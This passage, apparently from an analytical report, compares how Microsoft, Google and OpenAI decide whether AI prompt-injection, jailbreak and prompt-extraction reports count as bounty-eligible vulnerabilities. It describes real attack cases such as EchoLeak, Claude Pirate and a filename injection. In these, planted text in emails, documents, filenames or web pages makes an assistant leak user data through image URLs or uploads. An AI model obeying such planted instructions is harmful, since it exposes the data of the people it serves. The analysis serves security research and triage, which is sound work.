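OpenAI (2025) makes the same distinction more formally in its later rules for assigning CVE IDs, the reference numbers in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The rules cover technical flaws that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of OpenAI's systems, distributed software and data, but exclude jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses. OpenAI still calls these "AI model safety vulnerabilities", even though it keeps them out of the security process. It also generally assigns no CVE ID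 to flaws on its own servers, so even an accepted report of an attack on ChatGPT may not appear in the catalogue. Outsiders therefore can't use CVE records to count how many prompt injection reports OpenAI has accepted.

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, announced in March 2026, accepts issues that pose real risks "even if they don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability". Its clause on text that hijacks a victim's agent applies the victim condition to agents. In the same announcement, OpenAI directs reports of access beyond a user's permissions to its existing Security Bug Bounty, in a clause that states the boundary condition almost word for word.

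OpenAI has split the test between two programmes. This works well for a pure boundary case, such as a user who reaches a paid feature without paying. It works less well for the planted email, which hijacks Maria's assistant and also gives the attacker access to mail they had no right to read. The announcement lists that kind of attack under the safety programme, but the teams behind the two programmes triage submissions together and may reroute them. Acceptance by the safety programme does not show whether OpenAI regards the attack as a security vulnerability. The choice of programme can also affect the reward, since the safety programme has a much lower maximum.

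The split between OpenAI's programmes does not fully separate cases with a victim from cases where a trust boundary is crossed. The safety programme also accepts reports of an agent taking some other potentially harmful action, if they show plausible and material harm. OpenAI does not require an outside attacker for this category, so as worded it could include an agent that misunderstands an ordinary request and deletes its own user's files. The victim would be the prompter and nobody would have attacked anyone, so the case would meet neither the victim condition nor the trust-boundary condition.

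SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports that the rules cover products that act for a user or access data as that user, including the Atlas browser and the coding agent Codex. They also cover flaws in connectors and in integrations built on MCP, a standard for linking assistants to outside tools and data, if someone could abuse those flaws to cause material harm. The highest rewards go to reports that describe a severe, consistently reproducible issue and give clear steps for fixing or reducing it.

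That last requirement recalls OpenAI's argument from 2023, as does the company's rule for flaws outside the listed categories. OpenAI may reward these case by case if they create a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". It still excludes general jailbreaks from the public programme, though it occasionally runs private campaigns on particular harms. Its examples of what it does not want are rude language and information that is easy to find with a search engine. A bypass that produced something much more dangerous would be harder to reject on those grounds, and OpenAI could accept it under the case-by-case clause.

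### The 50% rule

OpenAI also requires a third-party prompt injection to work at least 50% of the time, which is not part of the victim or trust-boundary condition. This threshold makes a report easier to check, but it is a poor measure of danger.

Suppose planted text on a web page hijacks one visiting agent in twenty, and each visit is independent. The chance that at least one agent falls for it after *n* visits is:

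1 − 0.95ⁿ

If an attack works on one visit in twenty, the chance that it works at least once is about 51% after 14 visits, and the attacker can expect about 50 victims after a thousand. OpenAI's rule would exclude this attack, even though anyone with a moderately popular website could do real damage with it. An ordinary software flaw that worked one time in twenty would still be a flaw, since an attacker could keep trying.

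Triage staff have a different problem. A model can respond differently to the same input, so a report based on one lucky success may be impossible to confirm. When OpenAI raised its security rewards in November 2026, it told researchers that a reliable proof of concept helps engineers isolate a bug and see when attackers can exploit it, as Pogorelec reports. The same reasoning applies to injections. (The November changes concerned payouts and bonuses, and Pogorelec mentions no change in scope.)

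The announcement does not state how many attempts a researcher should make, which matters for attacks with success rates near the threshold. An attack with a true success rate of 30% has about a 15% chance of succeeding at least five times in ten attempts. A researcher could report such a result in good faith, and OpenAI could then fail to reproduce it. Requiring more attempts would reduce this problem but take more time for both sides.

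### When the company is the injured party

All three companies accept some findings that harm no user. These could still meet the victim condition if the company counts as "someone other than the prompter". Google comes close to this in its 2023 criteria, which exclude wrong model outputs with no feasible path to "Google or user harm".

But if any harm to a company were enough, the test would exclude almost nothing. A screenshot of a chatbot insulting a customer can embarrass the chatbot's maker, and every jailbreak breaks a rule the maker wanted to enforce. The boundary condition is narrower because it requires the attacker to have gained access to data, actions or functions that were closed to them. It explains most of what the companies accept, though some items fit it better than others.

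| Vendor | Accepted finding | Does the boundary condition explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | A working copy of a confidential model, built from its answers | Partly, since each query may be allowed |
| Microsoft | Sensitive facts about a confidential training set | Yes |
| Google | The exact architecture or weights of a confidential model | Yes |
| Google | Server-side features used without authorization | Yes |
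| Google | Inputs that reliably fool a security control | Yes, if the control protects something closed to the attacker |
| OpenAI | Proprietary information about a model's reasoning | Yes, if a model's refusal can act as a boundary |
| OpenAI | Evasion of an account ban | Yes, since the ban withdraws permission |
| OpenAI | Bypass of controls against automation | Weakly, since the user may be allowed to do each action by hand |
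| OpenAI | Disallowed actions by an agent on OpenAI's website at scale | Partly, depending on what the user could do without the agent |

Whether model theft counts as a vulnerability depends on how a company defines what was taken. Microsoft rates it Critical when the architecture or weights are confidential, and gives the example of an attacker who builds a functionally equivalent copy using only the model's responses. That attacker may never see a hidden file, because any customer could ask the same questions and read the same answers. A contract may be the only thing that forbids using those answers to build a rival model. This is closer to Google's example of unlimited contact lookups than to breaking into a system. Google's 2023 criteria avoided the difficulty by accepting only the extraction of a confidential model's exact architecture or weights, which ordinary answers aren't meant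 to reveal.

Microsoft's rows on training data work in a similar way. An attacker might infer what proportion of the records in a confidential dataset belong to a sensitive group, and it may be unclear whom that harms, if anyone. Microsoft bases severity on the classification of the data, so a triager needs to know how confidential the dataset was but does not have to identify a victim. If the attacker got the same data through a misconfigured storage account, Microsoft would use its ordinary information disclosure category.

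When a chatbot fails to refuse a request, the vendors generally say that no security boundary has failed. Google makes an exception for inputs that fool a model used as a security control. For example, if Google used a model to screen files for malware and an attacker found a small change that reliably made it classify a malicious file as safe, Google would accept the report because the model was there to protect something else.

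OpenAI excludes general jailbreaks but lists model output that returns proprietary information about reasoning as in scope. This exception is harder to explain, because the technique may be exactly the same as in an ordinary jailbreak. Suppose a user persuades a model to print working notes that OpenAI keeps hidden from users. That user wrote the instructions and ran them in their own session, and no other user lost anything.

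The boundary condition can explain the difference. OpenAI holds the hidden notes and has not given the prompter permission to read them, whereas a jailbroken model that writes a forbidden recipe need not reveal anyone else's records. On this reading, OpenAI treats printing the notes as reportable because it discloses OpenAI's data. But the model's refusal to print them may then be part of what enforces the boundary, and David C's account of language models suggests that this is weak protection.

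The companies also choose which of their secrets to treat this way. Microsoft excluded all of its system prompts. In 2023, Google accepted reports of system prompt extraction only if the prompt contained sensitive information. Google's rule is probably better for a triager because it depends on the secret itself, whereas Microsoft's could lead a researcher to ignore a password that a developer had left in a prompt. Microsoft might still accept the password under another category, but the researcher would have to know to report it that way.

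OpenAI lists ban evasion under its safety programme, along with manipulating account trust signals and bypassing controls against automation. It could also have put ban evasion in its security bounty with other unauthorized access, because a banned user who gets back in exceeds their permissions. It may have chosen the safety programme because a banned user can sometimes return by opening a new account under another name, without exploiting any flaw in the software that checks permissions. OpenAI's systems simply fail to identify the person as someone who was banned. This fits Google's idea of an abuse risk well, because the sign-up page has worked as designed and OpenAI cannot fix the problem by removing the page.

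## Would the three vendors reach the same verdict?

Microsoft, Google and OpenAI would probably agree on whether to accept four of the seven invented findings in the table below. All seven concern a vendor's own assistant, and each report is clear and new to the vendor. The second finding is the planted email from Maria's case. The attack works nearly every time in every finding except the last.

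Microsoft's verdicts are based on its AI severity classification and its Copilot bounty rules. Google's are based on the list of results it has accepted since October 2025 and, where that list has a gap, on its March 2025 rules. OpenAI's are based on its safety bounty, where it lists prompt injection. "Inference" marks a verdict drawn from a neighbouring clause because no clause covers the case directly.

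| Finding | Microsoft | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A user gets rude text | Rejects: offensive replies are a content issue | Rejects: content issues go to in-product feedback | Rejects: rude language is its own example of an excluded jailbreak |
| 2. An email makes the assistant leak the reader's mail, with no click | Accepts as Critical: another user's data, no interaction | Accepts: a leak of sensitive information without the user's approval | Accepts: attacker text hijacks a victim's agent and leaks data |
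| 3. The same leak needs one click | Accepts as Important: another user's data, one or more clicks | Accepts (inference): the result is the same leak | Accepts (inference): the result is the same leak |
| 4. Hidden text biases a summary that another person reads | Rejects: manipulated output is a content issue | Probably rejects (inference): the only result is misleading content | Probably rejects (inference): no leak and no harmful action |
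| 5. A user extracts the system prompt | Rejects: prompt extraction is out of scope | Accepts only if the prompt contains sensitive information (inference from the March 2025 rule) | Unclear (inference): the prompt may count as proprietary information |
| 6. A user extracts hidden reasoning | Probably rejects (inference): the closest row is prompt extraction | Probably rejects (inference): the closest clause requires the model's parameters | Accepts: output that returns proprietary information about reasoning |
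| 7. The leak in finding 2 works 30% of the time | Accepts (inference): the injection rows set no minimum success rate | Accepts (inference): the result is still a leak | Rejects under the safety bounty: the minimum is 50% |

Ten of the 21 verdicts are inferences, and some are safer than others. Those about the one-click leak are fairly safe. In its March 2025 rules, Google reserved the right to pay less for attacks that require "unusual user interaction", which suggests that it would reduce the reward rather than reject the report, and clicking a link is hardly unusual. OpenAI requires the attack to work at least half the time but does not explain how to count victims who never click. A researcher would presumably act as the victim, click the link, and measure the success rate from there.

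The biased summary is harder to judge. Suppose a manager asks an assistant to summarize five job applications, and one applicant has hidden an instruction in white text to rank that application first. The applicant was allowed to submit the document and sees nobody else's data, but the manager gets bad advice and a better candidate may not get the job.

Google's March 2025 rules might have covered this case because they accepted injections into tools whose responses are used to make decisions that directly affect victims. The results Google has accepted since October 2025 include nothing that broad, although hidden text that permanently altered the manager's assistant could still qualify. Google has dismissed one attack using invisible text in emails as social engineering, according to TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue*. Google therefore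 seems more likely to reject the report, but a researcher who could show that the summary decided who got the job would have a reasonable argument.

OpenAI's rules leave similar room for interpretation. Their clause on harmful actions by an agent requires material harm. Losing a job is material, but it's hard to call a summary an action. OpenAI's other flexible clause requires that the problem be fixable in discrete steps, and a model's tendency to treat the text it's given as true rarely is.

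### A leak that works three times in ten

Microsoft would presumably accept the 30% leak, but it might rate such an unreliable attack below Critical because it considers ease of exploitation when it sets severity. A Moderate flaw in the consumer version of Copilot could still earn up to $5,000, according to Microsoft's *Exciting updates to the Copilot AI bounty program* (2025).

A triager also has to see the attack work. On its 2024 bounty page, Microsoft asked for steps that would let its engineers reproduce the issue quickly. If the attack succeeds 30% of the time and attempts are independent, an engineer who tries it twice has a 49% chance of seeing no leak. Google requires reporters to verify their own findings, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. All three companies might therefore reject a report that contains only a screenshot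 of one successful attempt, even though only OpenAI has a published threshold.

OpenAI's rejection may not be final either. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI's safety bounty follows the rules of its security bounty, with several additions. If the 50% threshold is one of those additions, it need not apply to a report in the security programme. This report could belong there because the programme handles unauthorized access, and the attacker has read mail without permission. But a triager could still apply the threshold, because OpenAI lists third-party prompt injection under safety.

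### What is the leaked mailbox worth?

The vendors offer very different amounts even for findings they agree to accept. The table gives each vendor's highest reward for the planted email, before bonuses.

| Programme | No click needed | One click needed | Date of figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Copilot | $30,000 | $12,000 | November 2024 |
| Google, AI products | $15,000 | $15,000, if Google deducts nothing for the click | October 2025 |
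| OpenAI, safety | $7,500 | $7,500, if OpenAI deducts nothing for the click | March 2026 |
| OpenAI, security | $30,000 if critical, $100,000 if exceptional | Depends on the severity rating | November 2026 |

Microsoft offers twice as much as Google for the zero-click leak but may offer less for the one-click version, because its maximum falls by $18,000 when the victim has to click. Microsoft's table doesn't clearly separate ordinary use of an assistant from user interaction, and that classification can change the reward by more than Google's entire base reward for the same leak.

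Report quality matters nearly as much to Microsoft. In its 2024 award table, Microsoft offered $30,000 for a Critical flaw with a high-quality report, $20,000 with a medium-quality one and $12,000 with a low-quality one. So a low-quality report of the zero-click leak would have earned the same as a high-quality report of the one-click leak. The $30,000 figure still seems current, since Windows Central's *Microsoft pays security researchers $20M following AI-backed surge in bug reports* gave it as the maximum for a Copilot report in 2026.

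The Microsoft figures apply to consumer Copilot. If the mailbox belongs to an employer, the report probably concerns Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft's hacking-event bounty for that product paid between $250 and $30,000. According to the 2024 page, other researchers were to submit reports about related online services to a separate Microsoft 365 bounty.

SecurityWeek reports that Google's $15,000 reward applies to leaks from its flagship and standard products. The flagship group includes Gmail. According to Infosecurity Magazine, bonuses can raise Google's highest base reward from $20,000 to $30,000. If bonuses can also raise the reward for leaks by 50%, reporting the planted email could earn $22,500.

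Google reserves its $20,000 base reward for attacks that change a victim's account or data. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* describes this as the most serious of the programme's eight categories. An email that made the assistant delete Maria's mail could therefore earn $5,000 more than one that copied it to a stranger. Microsoft makes no such distinction, because it puts theft of another user's data and privileged actions on that user's behalf in the same row. Google's ranking is debatable, because a user can often restore deleted mail from a backup but can't undo a leak.

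OpenAI's payouts depend on which programme takes the report. When the safety bounty opened in March 2026, SecurityWeek put its maximum at $7,500. In November, OpenAI raised the rewards in its security bounty, and the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical findings more than quadrupled on average. Pogorelec reports no change to the safety bounty, so its maximum is probably still $7,500.

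A critical flaw in ChatGPT can now earn a base reward of $30,000 from OpenAI's security bounty, and the base maximum for exceptional critical findings is still $100,000. If OpenAI moved the planted email report from safety to security, the maximum base reward would be four times the safety bounty's with a critical rating and more than 13 times with an exceptional one. The researcher does not fully control which scale applies, because OpenAI may reroute the report.

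These maximums are a poor guide to what a researcher is likely to earn. By October 2025, Google had paid just over $430,000 for AI-related issues, according to *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025), which equals about 32 awards at the $13,337 maximum of its old abuse programme. Rewards are also weak evidence of how serious a company considers a flaw, because they depend on its budget and on how much it wants researchers to examine a product.

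### What other vendors put in writing

Other AI vendors seem to agree with these three on the clearest cases. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025, revised January 2026), Piao, Li and Woods examined how 264 AI vendors handle reports of flaws. They chose the vendors from lists of AI products kept by the market research firm Gartner, then looked for each vendor's policy on its website, on bug bounty platforms and through search engines.

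The researchers found no reporting channel at 96 of the companies. The other 168 had anything from just an email address to a bounty, and only 48 of them mentioned AI flaws. The researchers divided the relevant passages from those 48 policies into 422 pieces and sorted them by theme. To check the method, two researchers independently sorted the same 100 pieces. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

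Piao and colleagues then counted how often the policies placed particular kinds of flaw in or out of scope. These are six of the results:

| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws defined by a security goal, such as control of access to data | 29 | 3 | 91% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
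| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The highest and lowest rates fit the verdicts of Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. All nine mentions of data-access flaws were in scope, and the planted email exploits a flaw of that kind. Most policies that mentioned jailbreaks excluded them, and the three companies also exclude the case of the user who gets rude text.

The rate of 10 in 14 for prompt injection is harder to interpret because the term covers both the leaked mailbox and the biased summary. Microsoft accepts the first and rejects the second, and the other two companies probably do the same. A policy that accepts "prompt injection" may cover only the kind that leaks data, and one that excludes it may be meant to rule out users attacking their own sessions.

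The gap between 91% and 27% has a similar problem, since a security goal describes what went wrong, while a jailbreak is a technique. A company that excludes jailbreaks can still accept a report in which a jailbreak exposed another customer's records, because it would classify that report by its result.

The numbers are also small. The 11 mentions of jailbreaking come from at most 11 companies, or about 4% of the sample. If two of the companies that exclude jailbreaks accepted them instead, the acceptance rate would rise from 27% to 45%. The 32 mentions of security goals cover six kinds of flaw, and a single policy can mention several, so they may come from fewer than 32 companies.

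Nor does excluding jailbreaks mean that a company applies the victim and trust-boundary test. Piao and colleagues also recorded why vendors excluded AI flaws of all kinds:

- eight cited a lack of demonstrable impact
- seven regarded the behaviour as expected
- five objected that the problem could not be reproduced
- four considered the risk low
- two argued that they could not patch it.

Lack of impact is the only criterion that comes close to testing who was harmed or what permission the attacker exceeded. OpenAI's 50% threshold is about whether a result can be reproduced, a concern other vendors evidently share.

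The study found no common approach to pricing either. Of 33 bounties with public rewards for AI flaws, 20 used the same scale as for ordinary flaws. Nine paid more for AI flaws than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. OpenAI's safety bounty, which opened after the researchers collected their data, would be closest to the four that paid less.

Piao and colleagues' data ended in August 2025, and all three companies have changed their rules since. They placed OpenAI among vendors that took AI reports through a separate channel without paying for them, but that classification became outdated when OpenAI opened its safety bounty in March 2026. The data also predate Google's dedicated AI programme and Microsoft's removal of model manipulation from its awards.

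A larger limitation is that the researchers studied policies, not the decisions triagers made under them. They classed 115 vendors as silent on AI, but a silent vendor may still accept AI reports under its general rules. The policy for the coding tool Cursor, for example, did not mention AI flaws, yet the company patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run arbitrary code. Ten other vendors ran private bounties whose rules outsiders could not see. The study therefore cannot show how often companies accept prompt injection reports, or how they treat a report that falls between two clauses.

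### Which differences concern the test?

Microsoft, Google and OpenAI differ mostly over severity, eligibility and payouts rather than the test itself. A required click changes the severity of the leak, and so Microsoft's payout, but the attacker still gets mail they had no right to read. The 30% success rate matters because OpenAI's safety programme has an entry requirement. That programme's low maximum payout also accounts for much of the difference in price. The same planted email could earn a researcher tens of thousands of dollars more from one company than from another, even if both agreed that the attack had a victim.

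The vendors disagree about whether revealing the system prompt or the hidden reasoning counts as a vulnerability. No other user loses anything when either is revealed, so the verdict depends on whether the user crossed a trust boundary, and the companies differ on which of their hidden texts a user has no permission to read. OpenAI may protect its models' reasoning because a competitor could use it to train a rival model.

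The vendors may disagree less about hidden reasoning than it appears. Neither Microsoft's severity table nor Google's March 2025 rules mentions it, so Microsoft could still decide that hidden reasoning is confidential, unlike a system prompt.

The three companies would probably all decline to count the biased summary as a vulnerability, although the test as worded would count it. The manager who reads the summary is a victim of someone else's hidden text, which is all the victim condition requires. Microsoft excludes the finding outright, while Google and OpenAI leave a little more room for a case with serious consequences.

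This shared exclusion covers many of the harms that people report. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the publicly reported AI incidents that Piao and colleagues examined, but only 5% of the vendors accepted reports of such problems. The 41% figure comes from a database that relies heavily on news coverage, so it probably overstates the share of harms that journalists can easily see. A leaked mailbox may never make the news if nobody detects the attacker.

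## Do vendors' decisions follow their written rules?

In the cases that have become public, vendors have usually followed their rules when a stranger's text made an assistant leak its user's data. However, researchers have contested several refusals. These happened mainly because a triager misread the attack, the company and the researcher disagreed about whether a boundary existed, or the company held the user responsible for a click or for a risk it had warned about.

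| Finding | Who controlled the input? | Who was exposed? | Vendor's answer | What the rules implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An email makes Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data (EchoLeak) | A stranger | The email's recipient | Microsoft accepted it | Accept |
| Planted text makes OpenAI's Codex app leak secrets | A third party | The person using Codex | OpenAI accepted it | Accept |
| A document makes Claude upload its reader's chats | The document's author | The reader | Anthropic closed it, then said it was in scope | Accept |
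| Web text leaks data through OpenAI's log viewer | The text's author | A customer of the business using OpenAI's models | Closed as "not applicable", then reopened | Accept |
| John Russell's four Copilot findings | Mostly the user | No other user | Microsoft declined them | Decline, though one is arguable |
| A filename hijacks GitHub Copilot Chat | The author of a code repository | The developer who opens it | Microsoft declined it | Probably accept, at a reduced severity |
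| Hidden characters in a calendar invite mislead Gemini | The sender | The recipient | Google declined it | Probably decline |

### Leaks that vendors accepted

EchoLeak closely resembles Maria's planted email. Researchers at the startup Aim Security found that an attacker could email hidden instructions to a Microsoft 365 Copilot user. Copilot would read the message, follow the instructions and pull sensitive data out of the user's files. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the recipient did not have to click anything or interact with the message. Both of the test's conditions held, and Microsoft fixed the flaw. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a Spanish public vulnerability database, lists a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

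Nobody seems to have disputed that verdict, but fixing the flaw took five months. Aim reported it in January 2025, Microsoft tried a fix in April, and more problems turned up in May. Aim's cofounder Adir Gruss told Goldman that it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain the flaw to them. Microsoft said the attack had affected no customers.

*EchoLeak* (2025), a case study, describes an attack that could get Copilot to put stolen data into the address of a link, but the user had to click the link to send the data. Putting the data in an image's address removed the need for a click, because the browser fetches images automatically. Under Microsoft's severity table, that change would have raised the attack's rating from Important to Critical.

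Microsoft rated two other Copilot leaks in the same way. STAR Labs' *Microsoft 365 Copilot BizChat Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) lists a leak that needed no user interaction, which Microsoft rated Critical. A later STAR Labs entry (2026) lists one that did need interaction, which Microsoft rated Important. The two score 7.5 and 7.1 on the industry's standard ten-point scale, so the need for interaction seems to have mattered more to Microsoft than the small difference in score. The severity table leaves open whether ordinary use of an assistant counts as interaction. The Critical rating is weak evidence that it does not, because a business chat product normally does nothing until someone types, yet Microsoft recorded no interaction. However, the attacker might have been able to query the product directly.

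Microsoft's rating of SearchLeak fits the table less well. SearchLeak was a chain of three flaws that reached its victim through a link, so under the table it should have been Important at most. Microsoft rated it Critical, according to CPO Magazine's *"SearchLeak" Copilot Vulnerability Chain*. Microsoft therefore sometimes departs from its table in the researcher's favour, and researchers have little reason to write about those cases.

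Microsoft has also issued a fix for a Copilot flaw that leaked nothing. Its advisory lists the flaw as a "tampering" vulnerability, with a high impact on integrity and none on confidentiality. Those scores don't show whether the attacker could change a user's data or only Copilot's answer. The decision follows Microsoft's severity table if the attacker could change data, but if only an answer could be changed, Microsoft accepted something that the table classes as a content issue.

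OpenAI has accepted similar leaks as vulnerabilities. In 2025 it fixed ShadowLeak, in which text in a connected Gmail account made ChatGPT's agent send private data to an attacker. The researchers who found it told The Record that the same technique could work through Google Drive, Dropbox and other connected services. In 2026 the desktop app for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had a flaw much like the last step of EchoLeak. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-14898* describes how planted text could make the model write an image address containing passwords or source code, and the app fetched the image without the user clicking anything. The flaw has a CVE number, which jailbreaks and policy bypasses do not get under OpenAI's rules.

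Google fixed three flaws in Gemini that the security company Tenable found. Tenable says such attacks need a way in for the attacker's text and a way out for the user's data, which is close to OpenAI's advice about sources and sinks. Google had already blocked several ways out, for example by redirecting links in Gemini's answers through its own address and cutting off suspicious output. It evidently considered leaks from Gemini a security problem before Tenable reported these flaws.

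### When the triager misreads the attack

In October 2025 Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, reported a leak in Anthropic's Claude. Claude could run code in a sandbox that could reach only a short list of internet sites, including Anthropic's own service for developers. *Claude Pirate*, Rehberger's account on Embrace The Red, explains how an attacker could exploit this. The attacker plants instructions in a document and waits for someone to ask Claude to analyse it. Claude then copies the person's recent chats into a file and uploads it with the attacker's access key, so the file arrives in the attacker's account.

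Rehberger submitted the report on October 25. About an hour later, Anthropic's programme closed it as out of scope, calling it a model safety issue. On October 30, Anthropic confirmed that such leaks were in scope and blamed a "process hiccup" for the closure. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration*, the correction came after Rehberger had published the attack.

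Applying the four triage questions would have prevented this mistake. A stranger wrote the instructions, they ran in the reader's session, the reader's chats leaked, and the stranger had no permission to see those chats. The triager seems to have classified the report by its technique, since a model that follows text it should have ignored looks like a jailbreak. Rehberger objected, "Safety protects you from accidents. Security protects you from adversaries." He suggested changing the sandbox rather than the model, so that Claude could communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

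Another possible explanation for the closure is that the triager regarded the leak as a documented risk that belonged in product feedback. Anthropic's documentation warned that planted text could make Claude send data to outsiders. It advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it did something unexpected, and to report problems with the thumbs-down button. But Anthropic did not defend the closure on those grounds, and few people who ask for a summary will be watching for an upload.

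A report to OpenAI took longer to resolve. In November 2025 the security company PromptArmor reported a flaw in the page where developers read logs of their applications' conversations. PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs* demonstrates the flaw with a mock application that helps a bank check its customers' identities. The application reads a customer's records along with web material in which an attacker has planted instructions. These instructions lead the model to write an image address containing the customer's data. The application blocks the answer as suspicious, but when a developer later opens the log to investigate, OpenAI's page displays the image, which sends the data to the attacker.

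PromptArmor answered several rounds of questions, and the report was closed as "not applicable" on December 4, 17 days after submission. OpenAI reopened it on January 22, 2026, after PromptArmor published its article, and said a fix was under way. OpenAI had not seen the original report because Bugcrowd, which runs its bounty platform, had handled triage.

This attack is harder to interpret than Rehberger's. The bank employee who used the application, the developer who opened the log and the customer whose data leaked were three different people, and none of them wrote the instructions. A triager might also hold the application's developer responsible for the unsafe output, although the developer had blocked it and OpenAI's own page undid the protection. OpenAI's exception for verifiable security impact would also have covered a page that sends a customer's records to a stranger. The Codex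 flaw worked in almost the same way, yet it has a CVE number, while this report was initially closed. The outcome seems to have depended on who read the report and how well they understood it, since OpenAI itself accepted PromptArmor's finding once it had looked at it.

*URGENT* (Uzonyi, 2026) describes a report that was difficult to check. Uzonyi was using ChatGPT normally when it produced what looked like a stranger's medical records. The report was closed as "not reproducible", and a follow-up was marked as a duplicate. After a third submission, OpenAI investigated internally and confirmed an underlying technical issue that occurred "only in narrow conditions". The report received the highest priority rating and a $2,000 reward.

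Uzonyi treats the records as real, but OpenAI did not confirm that they belonged to another user or contained personal information. A language model can invent a convincing medical record, and an outsider cannot tell an invented record from a leaked one. A triager could not settle the question by rerunning the prompt either. Uzonyi sensibly recommends that someone with access to the company's logs check such a report before anyone closes it. If another person's data did leak, the report would have met the boundary condition in substance, even though nobody had attacked anything.

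### Did John Russell's reports cross a boundary?

Around January 2026, the security engineer John Russell published four findings about Copilot that Microsoft had declined. Direct and indirect prompt injections revealed the system prompt. Russell could also get forbidden file types past Copilot's upload filter by encoding the files as text, and run commands in the Linux sandbox that Copilot uses for code. According to HackingPassion, Microsoft closed the cases, saying the findings "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities".

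TecnetOne, an IT company that wrote about the dispute, reports that Microsoft assessed the findings against its published severity criteria and concluded that they crossed no defined security boundary, affected only the user's own session, and gave nobody unauthorized data or higher privileges. These points closely match the victim and boundary conditions. Microsoft was applying the test, and there is no sign that it misunderstood what Russell had done.

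The decision on the system prompt matches Microsoft's written rules, at least as they stood by June 2026. In the indirect version of the attack, a stranger's document makes Copilot show its system prompt to the person reading the document. The stranger learns nothing unless the attack also sends the prompt back. TecnetOne also cites OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. OWASP says a revealed system prompt is dangerous only if it contains sensitive data or enforces security controls. Google's 2025 rule on system prompts has a similar basis.

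Running commands in the sandbox is also a weak finding on its own. This ability was an intended feature under OpenAI's 2024 rules, and Russell's commands stayed inside the sandbox.

The upload filter best supports Russell's side. Microsoft had barred users from uploading certain files, and Russell uploaded them anyway. Read literally, the boundary condition covers this, because the user gained a function the product's policy did not allow. Microsoft's answer depends on what the filter protects. If it only keeps unsuitable files away from the model, a user who gets around it affects nobody else. A user who can already run commands in the sandbox could probably build the same file there, so the bypass would add little. The answer would change if the filter stopped malicious files from reaching storage shared with other customers.

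Russell also argued that the problem was specific to Microsoft, because Anthropic's Claude rejected inputs that Copilot accepted. This is a good reply to anyone who says that language models can never block such inputs. But Microsoft declined because, in its view, Copilot's failure gave the user no new power over someone else's data, and a filter can be weaker than a competitor's without giving the user that power.

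A restriction can become a boundary when the vendor presents it as protection against attackers. OpenAI's optional Lockdown Mode limits ChatGPT's outside connections to make leaks through prompt injection less likely. In November 2026, TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported that researchers at Check Point had got around Lockdown Mode with pop-up windows, and that OpenAI had patched the flaw. Check Point said the attack could start from a malicious prompt, a custom version of ChatGPT or a shared chat. Like Russell's upload trick, the attack bypassed a restriction in the product, but people turn on Lockdown Mode to protect their data from others, so a bypass can have a victim.

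Microsoft treated what Russell disclosed about Copilot as a limitation of the model, but about a week after the disclosure it patched Reprompt, an attack that could steal data from a Copilot user who clicked a link. The two decisions are consistent because Reprompt exposed someone other than the attacker.

### When a user has clicked "trust"

Microsoft's decision about GitHub Copilot Chat is harder to reconcile with its severity table. This coding assistant includes the names of a project's files in its prompt to the model. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* describes a file whose name tells any AI assistant to open it and follow the instructions inside. Those instructions tell Copilot to run a program that sends data from the developer's computer to a website. An attacker could put the files in a shared code repository, and a developer who downloaded it could then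 trigger the attack by sending Copilot any message, even "hello".

The attacker and the victim are clearly different people, and the attacker gains data without permission. The attack did not work every time, and Tenable noted that some actions required the developer's approval. By analogy with a leak that needs a click, Microsoft's table implied that Microsoft should accept the report but rate it as less severe because of the required approvals.

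Microsoft declined Tenable's report on October 3, 2025, saying the behaviour matched the intended design of Workspace Trust, a feature of the code editor that asks developers whether they trust whoever wrote the files in a folder. Microsoft took longer to decide than Anthropic's triager. Tenable had submitted the report on August 6 and sent a video of the attack on September 10, so a simple misreading is unlikely. Microsoft seems to have decided that the developer had accepted the risk.

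There is a principled argument for treating a clicked link differently from a trusted folder. A developer who marks a folder as trusted has agreed to let its contents run, while someone who clicks a link in an email has not agreed to hand over their mailbox. On this view, an attacker who runs code from the trusted folder stays within the permission the developer granted. Raymond Chen makes much the same argument about people who run suspicious scripts.

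But a developer may trust a folder in order to run its code and still not expect an assistant to follow instructions in a filename. Asking for approval of each action helps only if people read the requests. Tenable points out that developers may approve actions quickly without understanding them, and that running a setup program is an ordinary step in many projects. An approval screen is much stronger evidence of consent when it states that a program will send data to an unknown website than when it shows only a familiar command.

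OpenAI has accepted a somewhat similar attack on Codex as a vulnerability. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting* (2026) describes an attack in which the victim has to open a malicious folder, whose configuration files can then run the attacker's code. OpenAI issued an update, and the flaw has a CVE number. OpenAI therefore did not treat the decision to open a stranger's folder as consent to everything in it. The cases differ, though, because the Codex flaw lay in how the software handled settings, and opening the folder appears to have been enough to trigger the attack.

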